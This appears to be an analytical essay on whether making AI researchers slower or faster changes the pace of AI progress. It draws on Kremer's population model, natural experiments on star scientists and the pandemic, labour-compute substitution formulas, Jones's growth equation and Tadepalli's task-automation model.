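The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the farming, cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, followed by mainland Australia, where people were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer points out that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four surviving regions would have only a 1 in 24 chance of falling into exactly this order.

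One in 24 isn't overwhelming evidence, and the figure assumes that the regions differed in no relevant way except size. Kremer's model does less well at predicting the actual population densities. When he set g to match the Old World, the model gave the Americas about 0.056 people per square kilometre, around a sixth of the estimate in the table, which is itself at the low end of historians' estimates. He suggests that differences in land quality and date of separation may explain the gap, and accepts that the model may be too simple.

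Climate may explain some of the technological gap between Australia and the Old World, since more than half of Australia is desert, where hunter-gatherers have little use for a plough. Crops and animals may also matter, because the Old World had wheat, rice, cattle and horses, while Australia had few species that anyone could easily farm. Larger landmasses tend to have more species, so differences in what people could farm could produce much the same ranking as Kremer's theory. These explanations seriously weaken the comparison between the Old World and Australia. They don't entirely replace the theory, because farming feeds more people, and the larger population may account for some of farming's effect on later inventions.

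Farming can't explain the difference between Tasmania and the mainland, since neither had it. Climate doesn't seem to explain it either, since Tasmania's was fairly favourable and bone needles would probably have been useful on a cool, wet island. Archaeologists have found that the Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped. They had been isolated for about 10,000 years, longer than any other people known in human history, according to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used a mathematical model to argue that a population of about 4,000 had at some point become too small to pass complex skills from one generation to the next, as Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) recounts. Archaeologists still disagree about how far population size explains the gain and loss of tools elsewhere.

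Losing contact with other societies is much like losing most of the inventors, because contact matters largely by letting people use what others have worked out. Tasmania is therefore relevant even if it suffered from lost contact and not from having few people. Kremer makes the same point about modern Belgium, a small country that is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere. Ancient Britain is another example. The sea cut it off around 5500 BC, it fell behind the continent, and immigrants brought farming about 1,500 years later.

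The objections are compatible with a weaker kind of timetable, in which land and climate determine how fast each region can advance. They don't support the idea that technology arrives by date, because about 11,500 years passed in all these places with very different results. But Kremer's regions differed in population, and nobody supposes that Tasmanians thought more slowly than Europeans. To apply his result to slower researchers, we have to assume that a population thinking at half speed is like a population half the size.

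## Whether more researchers can replace faster or abler ones

If halving a population's thinking speed had the same effect as halving its size, an AI company could make up for slower researchers by hiring more of them. One reply to Greenblatt's thought experiment is that AI companies whose researchers became 50 times slower would hire 100 times as many and not be much worse off.

How good this reply is depends mostly on the parallelization penalty, λ, the exponent by which extra parallel labour raises research output. Let s be the speed of the researchers and N their number, both compared with today's. Then

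research output = s · N^λ

In this formula, doubling the researchers' speed doubles their contribution, but doubling their number does so only if λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to match a doubling of speed. The formula leaves out compute, so it covers only the researchers' contribution and assumes that they have enough of it.

### Why extra people add less and less

Some of the extra researchers repeat each other's work. The survey of academics that Clancy reviews implied a risk of about 2.5% per project that someone else gets there first. If every such project is wasted and the risk grows in proportion to the number of researchers, a 1% increase in researchers would raise output by about 0.97%, so such duplication hardly matters at present numbers. The calculation doesn't work for 100 times as many researchers, because it would put the risk above 100%. AI companies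 also keep many of their methods secret, so they presumably duplicate each other's work more than academics do.

Larger groups are also harder to coordinate. Ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand people form 499,500, so in a large laboratory most researchers can't know what most of the others are doing. Managers, meetings and written reports help, but they take up working time.

The hardest problem to fix by adding researchers is that some steps have to follow one another. Suppose a fifth of a one-year project is a chain of reasoning that only one person can work on at a time. However many people share the rest, the project takes at least a fifth of a year, and if everyone thinks 50 times slower, it takes at least ten years. The company could instead run 100 times as many projects side by side, each taking 50 years. After the first 50 years it would finish projects at twice the old rate,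 but until then nobody could use the results to decide what to try next.

### Fifty times slower, a hundred times as many

With s = 1/50 and N = 100, output is 100^λ/50 times today's. The last column of the table gives the number of researchers needed to restore today's output, which is 50^(1/λ) times today's number.

| λ | Output with 100 times as many researchers | Researchers needed to restore output |
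|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twice today's | 50 times as many |
| 0.7 | About half | About 270 times as many |
| 0.55 | About a quarter | About 1,200 times as many |
| 0.4 | About an eighth | About 18,000 times as many |

Hiring 100 times as many people makes up for the lost speed only if λ is at least 0.85. If λ is 0.4, a company that now employs 1,000 researchers would need 18 million.

Greenblatt's civilization would be worse off than the table suggests, because its people also learn 50 times more slowly. A whole career there wouldn't contain enough thinking for a doctorate. It isn't obvious that a hundred people who have each learned the first few months of a subject could replace one who has learned all of it. The narrower version of the question avoids this problem, because the AI researchers being slowed down already know their field.

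### What anyone knows about λ

There is very little evidence about the value of λ, and most of the numbers in use are assumptions or guesses. Solomonoff's equations for computing and Kremer's for world population both make progress proportional to the number of people, which means setting λ to 1. A λ below 1 would bring Kremer's prediction for the Americas closer to historians' estimates, because having a small population would be less of a disadvantage, but there are other possible explanations for the difference.

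For AI research, the figures are forecasters' judgments. In one online exchange, a participant used a median of 0.4 for the exponent and thought that another researcher saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2. A second participant found this hard to believe. At 0.4, a thousand researchers of average skill achieve no more than one such researcher working 16 times as fast (1,000^0.4 ≈ 16), and at 0.2 no more than one working four times as fast. It does seem implausible that one ordinary engineer working at 16 times normal speed could match the research staff of a leading AI company.

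The same exponent of 0.4 looks much more reasonable over a shorter range. It implies that a thousand researchers do as much as a hundred working 2.5 times as fast, which the second participant thought quite possible. That participant's median estimate of the exponent was about 0.55 for the changes in staff numbers likely in practice.

So λ probably isn't a single number. A second researcher can pick a different problem from the first and lose almost nothing, but the ten-thousandth has to fit their work around everyone else's. If the penalty for adding researchers grows with the size of the field, an estimate based on modest changes in staff overstates the gain from hiring 100 times as many.

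The two participants also weren't sure that they meant the same thing by λ. One was asking how much worse it is to add people than to add speed. The other's figure may also have included the effect of running short of compute. The difference matters a great deal. Suppose that compute stays fixed, so that output rises less than in proportion to what the researchers contribute:

output = (s · N^λ)^β

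with β below 1. An economist who compares laboratories with different numbers of staff and similar compute can observe only the product λ · β. If that product is 0.4, it could be that λ is 0.4 and β is 1, or that λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. In the first case, researchers who are 50 times slower and 100 times as numerous produce 87% less than today's researchers. In the second they produce only 11% less.

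Data on staff numbers can't show which case is right. Separating the two exponents would require cases where researchers' speed changed but their number didn't, and these are very rare. Data on staff numbers also tend to mix the effect of λ with that of changes in ability, since a laboratory that grows quickly may have to accept weaker applicants.

### The wage bill

Even if λ were close to 1, employers would have to pay the new researchers. Suppose an AI company spends equal amounts on research staff and compute. If it expands its research staff 100-fold at the same salary and keeps its compute spending constant, its total spending rises about fiftyfold, and compute falls from half of the budget to about 1%. If it starts out spending four times as much on compute as on staff, total spending still rises about 21-fold, and staff end up costing 25 times as much as compute.

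No company could afford this, and even one with the money would probably hire fewer people and buy more chips, accepting some loss of research labour. The person who raised this objection also argued that, if a change in researchers' speed would shift the balance of spending so far, it would be a strange coincidence for spending on researchers and chips to be about equal at the speed at which humans happen to think.

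The objection depends on slow researchers earning as much as fast ones. If they became slow at every kind of work, other employers would value them less too, and their pay might fall to something like a fiftieth. A hundred times as many researchers would then cost only twice as much. The objection would be stronger if they became slow only at AI research, because they could still earn their present salaries elsewhere and AI companies would have to match them. In either case, the companies would also need to find the people, and only a limited number can do frontier AI research at all.

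### How unequal researchers are

Hiring more researchers makes up for lost thinking time more easily than for lost ability, because a small share of the researchers in any field produces a large share of its results. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) classed about 5% of American academic life scientists as elite, using measures such as funding, citations, patents and prizes. The 112 they studied most closely had, on average, each published 139 papers and received more than 8,000 citations.

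Elite scientists also differ greatly in how often they are cited. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covers 452 eminent life scientists whose career citations ranged from 120 to 72,122. The study defined their fields using papers they had written in their last few years. These papers received 70 citations on average, but half received 35 or fewer and one received 6,598.

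These figures overstate differences in ability. Eminent scientists run large laboratories and put their names on work that other people did, and early success brings grants that make later success easier. If the most productive scientist in a field had never entered it, someone else might have run the laboratory, received the grants and made some of the discoveries.

Suppose five people in a field of 100 produce half of its results. Losing five people at random would reduce the field's output by about 5% on average, but losing those five would reduce it by half, unless the others could take over their problems. An estimate based on the average researcher would leave out most of that larger loss.

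Lowering everyone's ability can have a similar effect. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and only people at least three standard deviations above the average, about one in 740, can solve a certain problem. If everyone's ability falls by one standard deviation, the average person will be at today's 16th percentile. Only people who used to be at least four standard deviations above the average, about one in 32,000, will still be able to solve the problem. The field would need about 43 times as many people to have the same number who can solve it.

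If a problem is too hard for anyone in Greenblatt's civilization, hiring more researchers there would not help. It is unclear how many problems are like this. Teams often solve problems that none of their members could solve alone, and a less able researcher may reach the same answer more slowly by trying more things. The more often this happens, the better many ordinary researchers can substitute for a few exceptional ones.

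### Dismissals and bombs in Germany

Nobody can deliberately make a whole field less able, so economists use natural experiments: events that removed researchers or their equipment for reasons that had little to do with how the research was going.

The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and within about a decade Allied bombing had also destroyed university buildings and laboratories. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, and the bomb damage also varied. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, used these differences to compare the importance of people with that of physical capital, meaning buildings and equipment.

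Dismissing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. (A standard deviation here measures how widely output normally varies.) Losing 10% of its physical capital to bombs reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much. Only the damage from the dismissals persisted in the long run. Output fell much further when the dismissed scientists were stars, as one would expect if a few people produce a large part of the results.

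This is good evidence that scientists were harder to replace than laboratories, but weaker evidence about how much research depends on equipment when nobody can replace it. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, point out that anyone can buy ordinary laboratory buildings and basic equipment, and they consider the recovery Waldinger found consistent with this. Much of today's science needs more specialized and expensive machines, such as particle accelerators. Anyone with the money can buy AI chips, but if every AI company lost a tenth of its chips at once, the factories couldn't quickly replace them all.

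The results for departments are also hard to extend to a whole field. Many of the dismissed scientists found posts abroad, so science as a whole lost much less than Germany did. Part of a department's lasting decline may also have been a gain for its rivals, if promising young scientists went elsewhere because the best people had gone. But a department can recruit replacements from other departments, which would be impossible if all scientists became weaker. The first two points suggest that the German figures overstate the effect of a general loss of ability, and the third suggests that they understate it. The result for stars is probably the most relevant, because it shows that the loss depended on who left as well as how many.

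### When a star scientist dies

A sudden death removes a scientist completely, so no other country gains what the department loses. Azoulay and colleagues studied 112 elite life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They excluded deaths that coauthors could have foreseen and adjusted to beforehand. They followed the surviving coauthors, an average of 47 per scientist, and compared each with a researcher at a similar career stage and with a similar record who had coauthored with a living elite scientist.

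After the star's death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and didn't recover. Across 47 coauthors, that loss equals the normal output of two to four of them, on top of the star's own lost work.

The fall was only slightly larger among close and recent collaborators, so the need to replace a missing team member can't explain most of it. It was no larger when the star was well connected, which counts against the idea that coauthors had mainly lost access to grants. It was larger for coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's, and for those whose star was more widely cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

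The 2019 study complicates the picture by including people who had never worked with the star. Without this evidence, it would be clear that weakening the best researchers does harm beyond the drop in their own publications. The study covers 452 stars who died, some suddenly and some after long illness, and 3,076 small research fields in which they had been active. It defined each field by similarities in titles, abstracts and keywords, and compared it with similar fields whose stars had survived.

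Publications by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7%, while publications by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total, excluding the star's own papers, rose by about 5%. Given the standard error, the true change in the total could plausibly be anything from zero to a rise of about 11%. Research grants showed a similar pattern.

Most of the new papers came from scientists from other fields. These papers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge an eminent figure. They found little sign that the stars themselves had used their influence over funding or journals to keep others out, but fewer outsiders came in where a star's surviving collaborators had such influence.

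A small field can lose its best-known scientist and remain at least as active as before, perhaps with fresher ideas. This is a serious objection to treating a star's output as lost for good. Merton would have expected something like this, since he thought other people would usually make the same discoveries.

The study gives much less reason to expect that a whole science could replace its best researchers. The newcomers moved from other fields, and the study doesn't measure what those fields lost. If every field lost its best people at once, few able outsiders would be left to move in. A general fall in ability also wouldn't remove the deterrent, because the ablest of the weaker researchers would still be eminent and newcomers might be just as reluctant to challenge them.

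Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to other sciences, where teams are much smaller or equipment much more concentrated. Frontier AI research depends heavily on a few companies with very large clusters of chips, so outsiders may find it harder to enter than a field of biology.

### Research time lost in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic was closer to a slowdown of all researchers at once. Myers, Tham and colleagues, in *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*, surveyed researchers in the United States and Europe in April 2020. The 4,535 faculty members and heads of research groups who answered in full were working an average of 54 hours a week, down from 61 before the pandemic. Their research time fell by 24%, much more than their total working time.

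A researcher who spends 24% less time on research gets less done each week, much like one who thinks more slowly. But the loss was uneven. Research time fell by 30–40% in laboratory sciences such as biochemistry, while mathematicians, economists and computer scientists reported the smallest declines. Scientists with a child aged five or under lost considerably more time than otherwise similar scientists, and 21% of all respondents spent more time on research than before. Only 1.6% of the scientists contacted replied, and those whose lives had changed most may have been the most likely to reply.

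The first survey measured only time, but a follow-up in January 2021 also asked about results. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, found that working hours had almost recovered, to about two hours a week below normal, and that publications in 2020 were only moderately lower than in 2019. From those two figures alone, one might conclude that science could lose a good deal of research time with little effect on output.

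The figures for earlier stages of research are much worse. Among scientists who did no work on COVID-19, publications fell by 9%, submissions to journals by 15% and new projects by 36%. On average, they started about one project fewer than the three or so that a scientist in the sample would start in a normal year. The share of all respondents who started no new project rose from about 9% to about 27%.

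Papers take a long time to produce, so most of those published in 2020 came from work begun before the pandemic. Gao and colleagues suggest that scientists may also have used the year to write up old results and return to old data. If researchers in a field slowed down, they could do the same for a while, and their publications would then be a poor guide to how much research the field had lost.

We can't tell from the pandemic how much of the fall in new projects came from lost time, because scientists also lost access to laboratories, met fewer new collaborators and had more teaching to reorganize. The fall was about the same in nearly all fields, including those that had lost little research time at first, so time and laboratory access are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues think that part of it may be the loss of face-to-face contact, which researchers who merely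 thought more slowly would still have.

The pandemic also affected some subjects more than others. About a third of the respondents worked on COVID-19 in 2020, and they reported almost no change in publications, submissions or new projects. Researchers had less time overall, but they could still move to the problem that seemed most urgent. People from other fields might move into AI research in the same way if only AI research slowed down, but if everyone slowed down, AI could gain researchers only by taking them from fields that were already short of them.

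## What a slowdown does in the standard formulas of research output

No natural experiment comes close to a fifty-fold slowdown. Even the pandemic cut scientists' research time by only about a quarter. To estimate the effects of much larger changes, economists and AI forecasters use formulas for research output. These formulas show which assumptions about labour and compute imply a large effect and which imply a small one, but they aren't evidence themselves.

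### Labour and compute in one formula

The most common formula for research effort has a constant elasticity of substitution, which means that labour and compute can replace each other equally readily whatever the amounts of each:

F = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- F is research effort.
- K is the compute available for research.
- L is research labour, which falls if researchers become fewer or slower.
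- a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (rho) sets how readily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

For simplicity, we measure everything in multiples of today's amount, so K, L and F all equal 1 now. If a is 0.5, 1% more labour raises research effort by about 0.5%, and so does 1% more compute.

Labour and compute are complements if ρ is negative, which makes σ less than 1, and substitutes if ρ is positive, up to its maximum of 1. The exponent 1/ρ is undefined at ρ = 0, but as ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches K^a · L^(1−a), where σ is 1.

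Suppose that ρ is −0.4, a is 0.5, and labour falls to a fiftieth while compute stays the same. Then L^ρ is 50^0.4, or 4.78. The average of 4.78 and the compute term, which stays at 1, is 2.89. Raising 2.89 to the power −2.5 gives 0.07, so research effort falls about 14-fold. If labour instead rises 50-fold, L^ρ is 0.21, the average is 0.60, and effort rises 3.5-fold. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and effort approaches 0.5 to the power −2.5, or 5.7 times its original level. Without more compute, adding researchers or speeding them up cannot raise effort above that.

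The table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ, taking progress to be proportional to research effort.

| Labour and compute | ρ | σ | Labour cut 50-fold | Labour raised 50-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong complements | −1 | 0.5 | 26 times slower | 2 times as fast | 2 |
| Complements | −0.4 | 0.71 | 14 times slower | 3.5 times as fast | 5.7 |
| Weak complements | −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times slower | 4.9 times as fast | 32 |
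| Middle case | 0 | 1 | 7 times slower | 7 times as fast | None |
| Substitutes | 0.61 | 2.58 | 2.7 times slower | 19 times as fast | None |

Apart from rounding, the slowdown and the speed-up in each row multiply to 50. This is because cutting labour 50-fold is the same as cutting both inputs 50-fold and then raising compute 50-fold, and with equal weights extra compute helps as much as extra labour. So with a at 0.5, someone who expects slow researchers to hold progress back more should expect fast ones to speed it up less.

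The weight a matters as much as ρ does. If ρ stays at −0.4 but a falls to 0.2, labour counts for more today. Progress is then 32 times slower with a fiftieth of the labour and 12 times as fast with 50 times the labour, and the ceiling is 56 times the current speed. If a is 0.8, progress is only four times slower with a fiftieth of the labour, and the ceiling is 1.7 times the current speed.

Two people could therefore agree that making researchers 50 times slower would make progress roughly 30 times slower, and still disagree sharply about how much speeding researchers up would help. One might think labour and compute are strong complements of equal weight, and expect the speed of progress to double at most. The other might think labour has most of the weight, and expect a twelvefold gain.

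The project-time formula, H/s + W, is a special case of the formula above. If H and W are shares of the project that add up to 1, speed is 1/(W + H/s), which is what the formula above gives when ρ = −1 and a is the waiting share. Assuming that researchers always follow the same steps therefore implies a σ of 0.5. If researchers can redesign their projects to use less of whatever is scarce, σ is higher.

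### How far to trust the numbers

The value of −0.4 comes from the economists Oberfield and Raval's estimate that σ between labour and capital in American factories is about 0.7. Epoch AI used this estimate to illustrate how a lack of compute could stop a software-only singularity. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, reconstructs that argument with the formula above and then criticizes it. Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, so the ceiling could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 100.

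The estimates usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. As Forethought points out, nobody has tested the formula over several orders of magnitude, and economists chose it largely because it is mathematically convenient. A fifty-fold slowdown is a smaller change than adding the millions of AI researchers Forethought had in mind, but it is still far outside the tested range.

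Factory data also cover only more or fewer workers, not workers who think faster or are much more capable. Most of the estimates cover short periods. When labour suddenly becomes plentiful, a company at first has to use the extra labour with its existing equipment and methods. Later it can find methods that suit the new balance, so σ tends to be higher in the long run. The same presumably applies when labour becomes scarce.

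The value of 2.58 is an estimate for AI research from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which used data on four AI companies. The paper's other estimate is close to zero. Taken literally, 2.58 implies that with no researchers at all, research effort would still be about a third of today's. Computers can search through variants of a method without much guidance, but it is hard to believe that they would make that much progress if nobody set up the search.

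The formula's problem at the top of the range is that it leaves out waiting time. With a σ of 2.58, researchers a million times faster would make progress more than 300,000 times as fast, even if each experiment still took days. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes a related objection to models of self-improving AI, which he thinks neglect the physical time needed to get from one system to its improved successor. He shows that capability can't become infinite by a finite date, as it does in Solomonoff's equations, unless that time shrinks towards zero.

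### Ideas that get harder to find

Progress depends on more than research effort, because the same effort may achieve less once researchers have made the easy discoveries. Many growth models of the early 1990s left this out and implied that more research should permanently raise the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized countries contradicted them. The effective number of researchers in the world rose roughly 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), while the percentage growth rate of technology stayed about the same.

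Jones's equation allows for this. With research effort F in it, as Whitfill and Wu write it, the equation is

dA/dt = θ · F^λ · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI could be the efficiency of the methods. dA/dt is how fast A rises, θ is a constant that sets the scale, and λ is the parallelization penalty. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

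growth rate of A = θ · F^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the right-hand side falls as A rises, so constant effort produces slower and slower percentage growth. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) reports estimates of 1 − φ of about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the American economy, assuming that λ is 1. Ideas have become harder to find in both, but much more gradually in chips.

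To keep A growing at a steady rate, effort has to grow too. If g is the growth rate of effort, F^λ grows at λg, and A^(1−φ) has to grow at the same rate for the two to stay in balance. In the long run, therefore,

growth rate of A = λ · g / (1 − φ)

This equation includes the growth of effort but not its amount. A one-off change in the amount of effort has what economists call a level effect, meaning that it permanently raises or lowers the path of technology without changing the long-run growth rate.

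*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which λ is 0.75, 1 − φ is 2.4 and research effort grows 4% a year, so technology grows 1.25% a year. Making technology immediately advance ten times faster would take a 21.5-fold jump in effort. If effort then went back to growing 4% a year, progress would gradually return to 1.25% a year. Sustaining the tenfold speed-up would require effort to grow 40% a year.

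### How long the delay lasts

A one-off cut has the same kind of effect in the other direction. Suppose effort has been growing at a steady rate g, falls 50-fold overnight, and then resumes growing at the same rate. If λ is 1, progress is at first 50 times slower. Effort returns to its level before the cut after (ln 50)/g years. From then on, it is always at the level it would have reached (ln 50)/g years earlier without the cut.

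Technology eventually follows the same pattern. In Jones's equation, A^(1−φ) rises each year in proportion to F^λ, so it works as a running total of all past effort. When effort grows exponentially, recent years make up most of that total, and what happened before the cut matters less and less. In the long run the field advances along its old path with a fixed delay:

delay = (ln 50) / g

If effort grows 6.7% a year, roughly the average rate for research on computer chips since the early 1970s, the delay is 3.91/0.067, or about 58 years. If effort triples every year, the growth rate is ln 3 = 1.10 and the delay is 3.6 years. Neither φ nor θ affects these figures. The same slowdown delays a fast-growing field much less because the field soon makes up the lost effort.

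The delay takes a while to build up. The table assumes 6.7% growth and a λ of 1.

| Years after the cut | Normal years of progress made since | Years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 19.2 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 43.5 |
| 100 | 42.5 | 57.5 |

Progress almost stops for the first two decades, although growth would recover in the long run. In the field where effort triples every year, researchers would be nearly a year behind after one year, 2.6 years behind after three and 3.4 years behind after five.

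In Jones's model, population growth is the only lasting source of growth in income per person, yet it accounts for only about a fifth of American growth since 1950. The rest came from changes with level effects, such as longer schooling and a larger share of people doing research. Level effects can last for generations, so dismissing one as temporary would be a mistake.

He also asks whether making researchers better could substitute for continually adding more of them. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive and everyone gets 20 years of it, productivity rises by a fixed amount and then stops rising. By the same reasoning, a fixed loss of ability would have a level effect, as long as the weaker researchers could still do the work.

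A smaller slowdown causes a smaller delay, though not in proportion. Halving effort delays progress by at most about ten years in the field where effort grows 6.7% a year, and by at most about seven and a half months in the one where it triples yearly. Under Jones's equation the slowed field partly recovers, because it still has the easier ideas to find and its effort keeps growing, so it doesn't keep falling further behind as it would if it always ran at half its normal rate.

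### From slower researchers to less effort

The delays of 58 years and 3.6 years assume a 50-fold cut in effort. If only labour falls 50-fold, effort falls by less, and the delay depends on σ. The delay is simplest to calculate if labour and compute grow at the same rate and have equal weight.

| Labour and compute | Fall in effort | Delay at 6.7% growth | Delay if inputs triple yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
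| Complements (σ = 0.71) | 14-fold | 40 years | 2.4 years |
| Middle case (σ = 1) | 7-fold | 29 years | 1.8 years |
| Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 2.7-fold | 15 years | 0.9 years |

In AI, compute has been growing faster than the number of researchers. If this continues and the two are complements, labour becomes the scarcer input, and the fall in effort grows from 14-fold towards the full 50-fold. If they are substitutes, compute contributes a growing share of research effort, and the slowdown matters less over time.

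Jones's equation applies the parallelization penalty, λ, to all research effort, so making researchers 50 times slower has the same effect as cutting their number by a factor of 50. If λ instead applies only to the number of researchers, as in the formula s · N^λ, a loss of speed reduces output more, and the delay becomes (ln 50)/(λ · g). Leaving compute aside, a λ of 0.75 would lengthen the 58-year delay to 78 years and the 3.6-year delay to 4.7 years.

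### When the inputs slow down too

The delay stays fixed only if labour and compute keep growing as they would have without the slowdown. This assumption is reasonable if only a small group of researchers slows down, but it doesn't hold for Greenblatt's civilization.

Suppose that everyone is 50 times slower and that the growth of research effort also falls 50-fold, from 6.7% a year to 0.13%. The long-run rate of progress then falls 50-fold too, so the slowdown has a growth effect as well as a level effect, and the gap keeps widening. After a century, the slower civilization would have made about two years' progress and be 98 years behind one running at normal speed.

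Reality might be somewhat less extreme. In Jones's model, research effort ultimately grows because the population does. People who think slowly might still have children at the usual rate, but they would also improve farming and medicine more slowly, which would probably hold back population growth. Research effort therefore seems unlikely to grow at anywhere near its present rate.

The assumption that effort triples every year could fail even for AI researchers alone. AI companies have expanded so fast partly because each generation of models was good enough to attract customers and investors. If progress almost stopped for two or three years, some of that money would probably go elsewhere, and effort would grow more slowly. On the other hand, companies that still believed in the technology might spend more to make up for slower researchers. The estimated delay of a few years is therefore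 more reliable for a mild slowdown than for a fifty-fold one.

### Tasks that still need people

All these formulas treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI research. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, building on earlier economic models of automation.

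In his model, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. People can do any task, but AI can do only a share m of them. On tasks that both can do, AI labour and human labour add up. The tasks are complements, with σ below 1, so neglecting one limits total research output. The company assigns people and AI to maximise that output, which usually means putting all the people on the tasks that AI can't do.

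Let L be human labour and X the labour that AI supplies, both counted in human researchers. Two limits then apply to research effort:

effort ≤ L + X

effort ≤ L / (1 − m)^(1/(1−σ))

The second limit is a ceiling on effort that holds however much AI labour there is. It is proportional to human labour, and it rises with m because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. With Tadepalli's central value for σ of 0.61, AI that can do half of the tasks can raise effort to at most 5.9 times what people could do alone. If it can do nine-tenths, the ceiling is about 370 times.

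Suppose AI supplies 20 times as much labour as the human staff. One unit of effort is what the staff could do alone at normal speed.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Effort now | People 50 times slower | AI 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 | 0.12 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 20 | 4.1 | 207 |
| 99% | 21 | 19 | 959 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, slowing the people cuts research effort about 41-fold, while speeding up the AI raises it by only about a fifth. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, slowing the people cuts effort by less than a tenth, while speeding up the AI raises it 46-fold. The importance of human speed therefore depends on how much of the work still needs people, and it can stay very high even after AI has taken over half of the tasks.

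It is hard to measure how fast m is rising, because there is no full public list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses data from METR, an organization that tests AI models, on the length of task that models can complete half of the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to that length and none above it. He estimates from METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At that rate, AI would need two or three doublings to go from 90% of tasks to 99%. This assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI, but choosing what to study may take an expert an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a week of programming.

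Tadepalli mainly asks whether AI progress could accelerate by itself, with no growth in compute or human staff. For that to happen, AI has to take on more tasks and also become cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do. If it only gets cheaper, the remaining human tasks hold research back, and if it only takes on more tasks, the company spreads the same AI labour more thinly. Both improvements have to be fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. His central estimates meet both conditions, but the one for efficiency only barely, since each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and the threshold is 2. Allowing for uncertainty, both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns against treating this figure as a probability because the data are so poor.

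*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise concludes, from indirect evidence, that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an acceleration if automation advances quickly enough. It finds the evidence on compute mixed. Tadepalli's model is weakest on compute, because his X depends only on the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute for experiments and for training new models, although he regards experimental compute as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. In the last row of the table, AI researchers that are 50 times faster raise research effort 46-fold only because they never have to wait for an experiment. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, do treat experimental compute as a separate input, and note that it could hold progress back if it and AI capability are strong complements.

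Two other simplifications make AI look less powerful than it might become. AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that one task, so the model leaves out any acceleration that came mainly from superhuman judgment. In the model, some tasks also always remain for people, however advanced the AI. Without that assumption, AI could eventually do all of the research, and human researchers would not hold it up, however slow they were.

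## Whether the harm from slowing researchers implies a gain from speeding them up

If labour and compute are complements of equal weight, slowing researchers down reduces progress far more than speeding them up increases it. Greenblatt and Lifland challenged this asymmetry in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (May 2025). They argued that anyone who expects slower and weaker staff to cripple an AI company should also expect faster and more capable staff to speed it up a great deal, unless today's researchers happen to be at some special level of speed and ability.

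### Three invented companies

The argument compares three companies with the same total compute, measured in H100s, a type of AI chip that Nvidia sells.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | None above the median at a frontier AI company | Like a frontier AI company after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
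| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The week, the year and the 50 years all represent one calendar year. SlowCorp's people work so slowly that they do only a week's work in that time, while AutomatedCorp's AI staff do 50 years' work. The number of chips differs only to keep total compute the same.

AutomatedCorp's factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working round the clock, so the AI systems think at most about 17 times as fast as people. Running them takes roughly a fifth of the company's compute, which leaves a little less for experiments than the table suggests.

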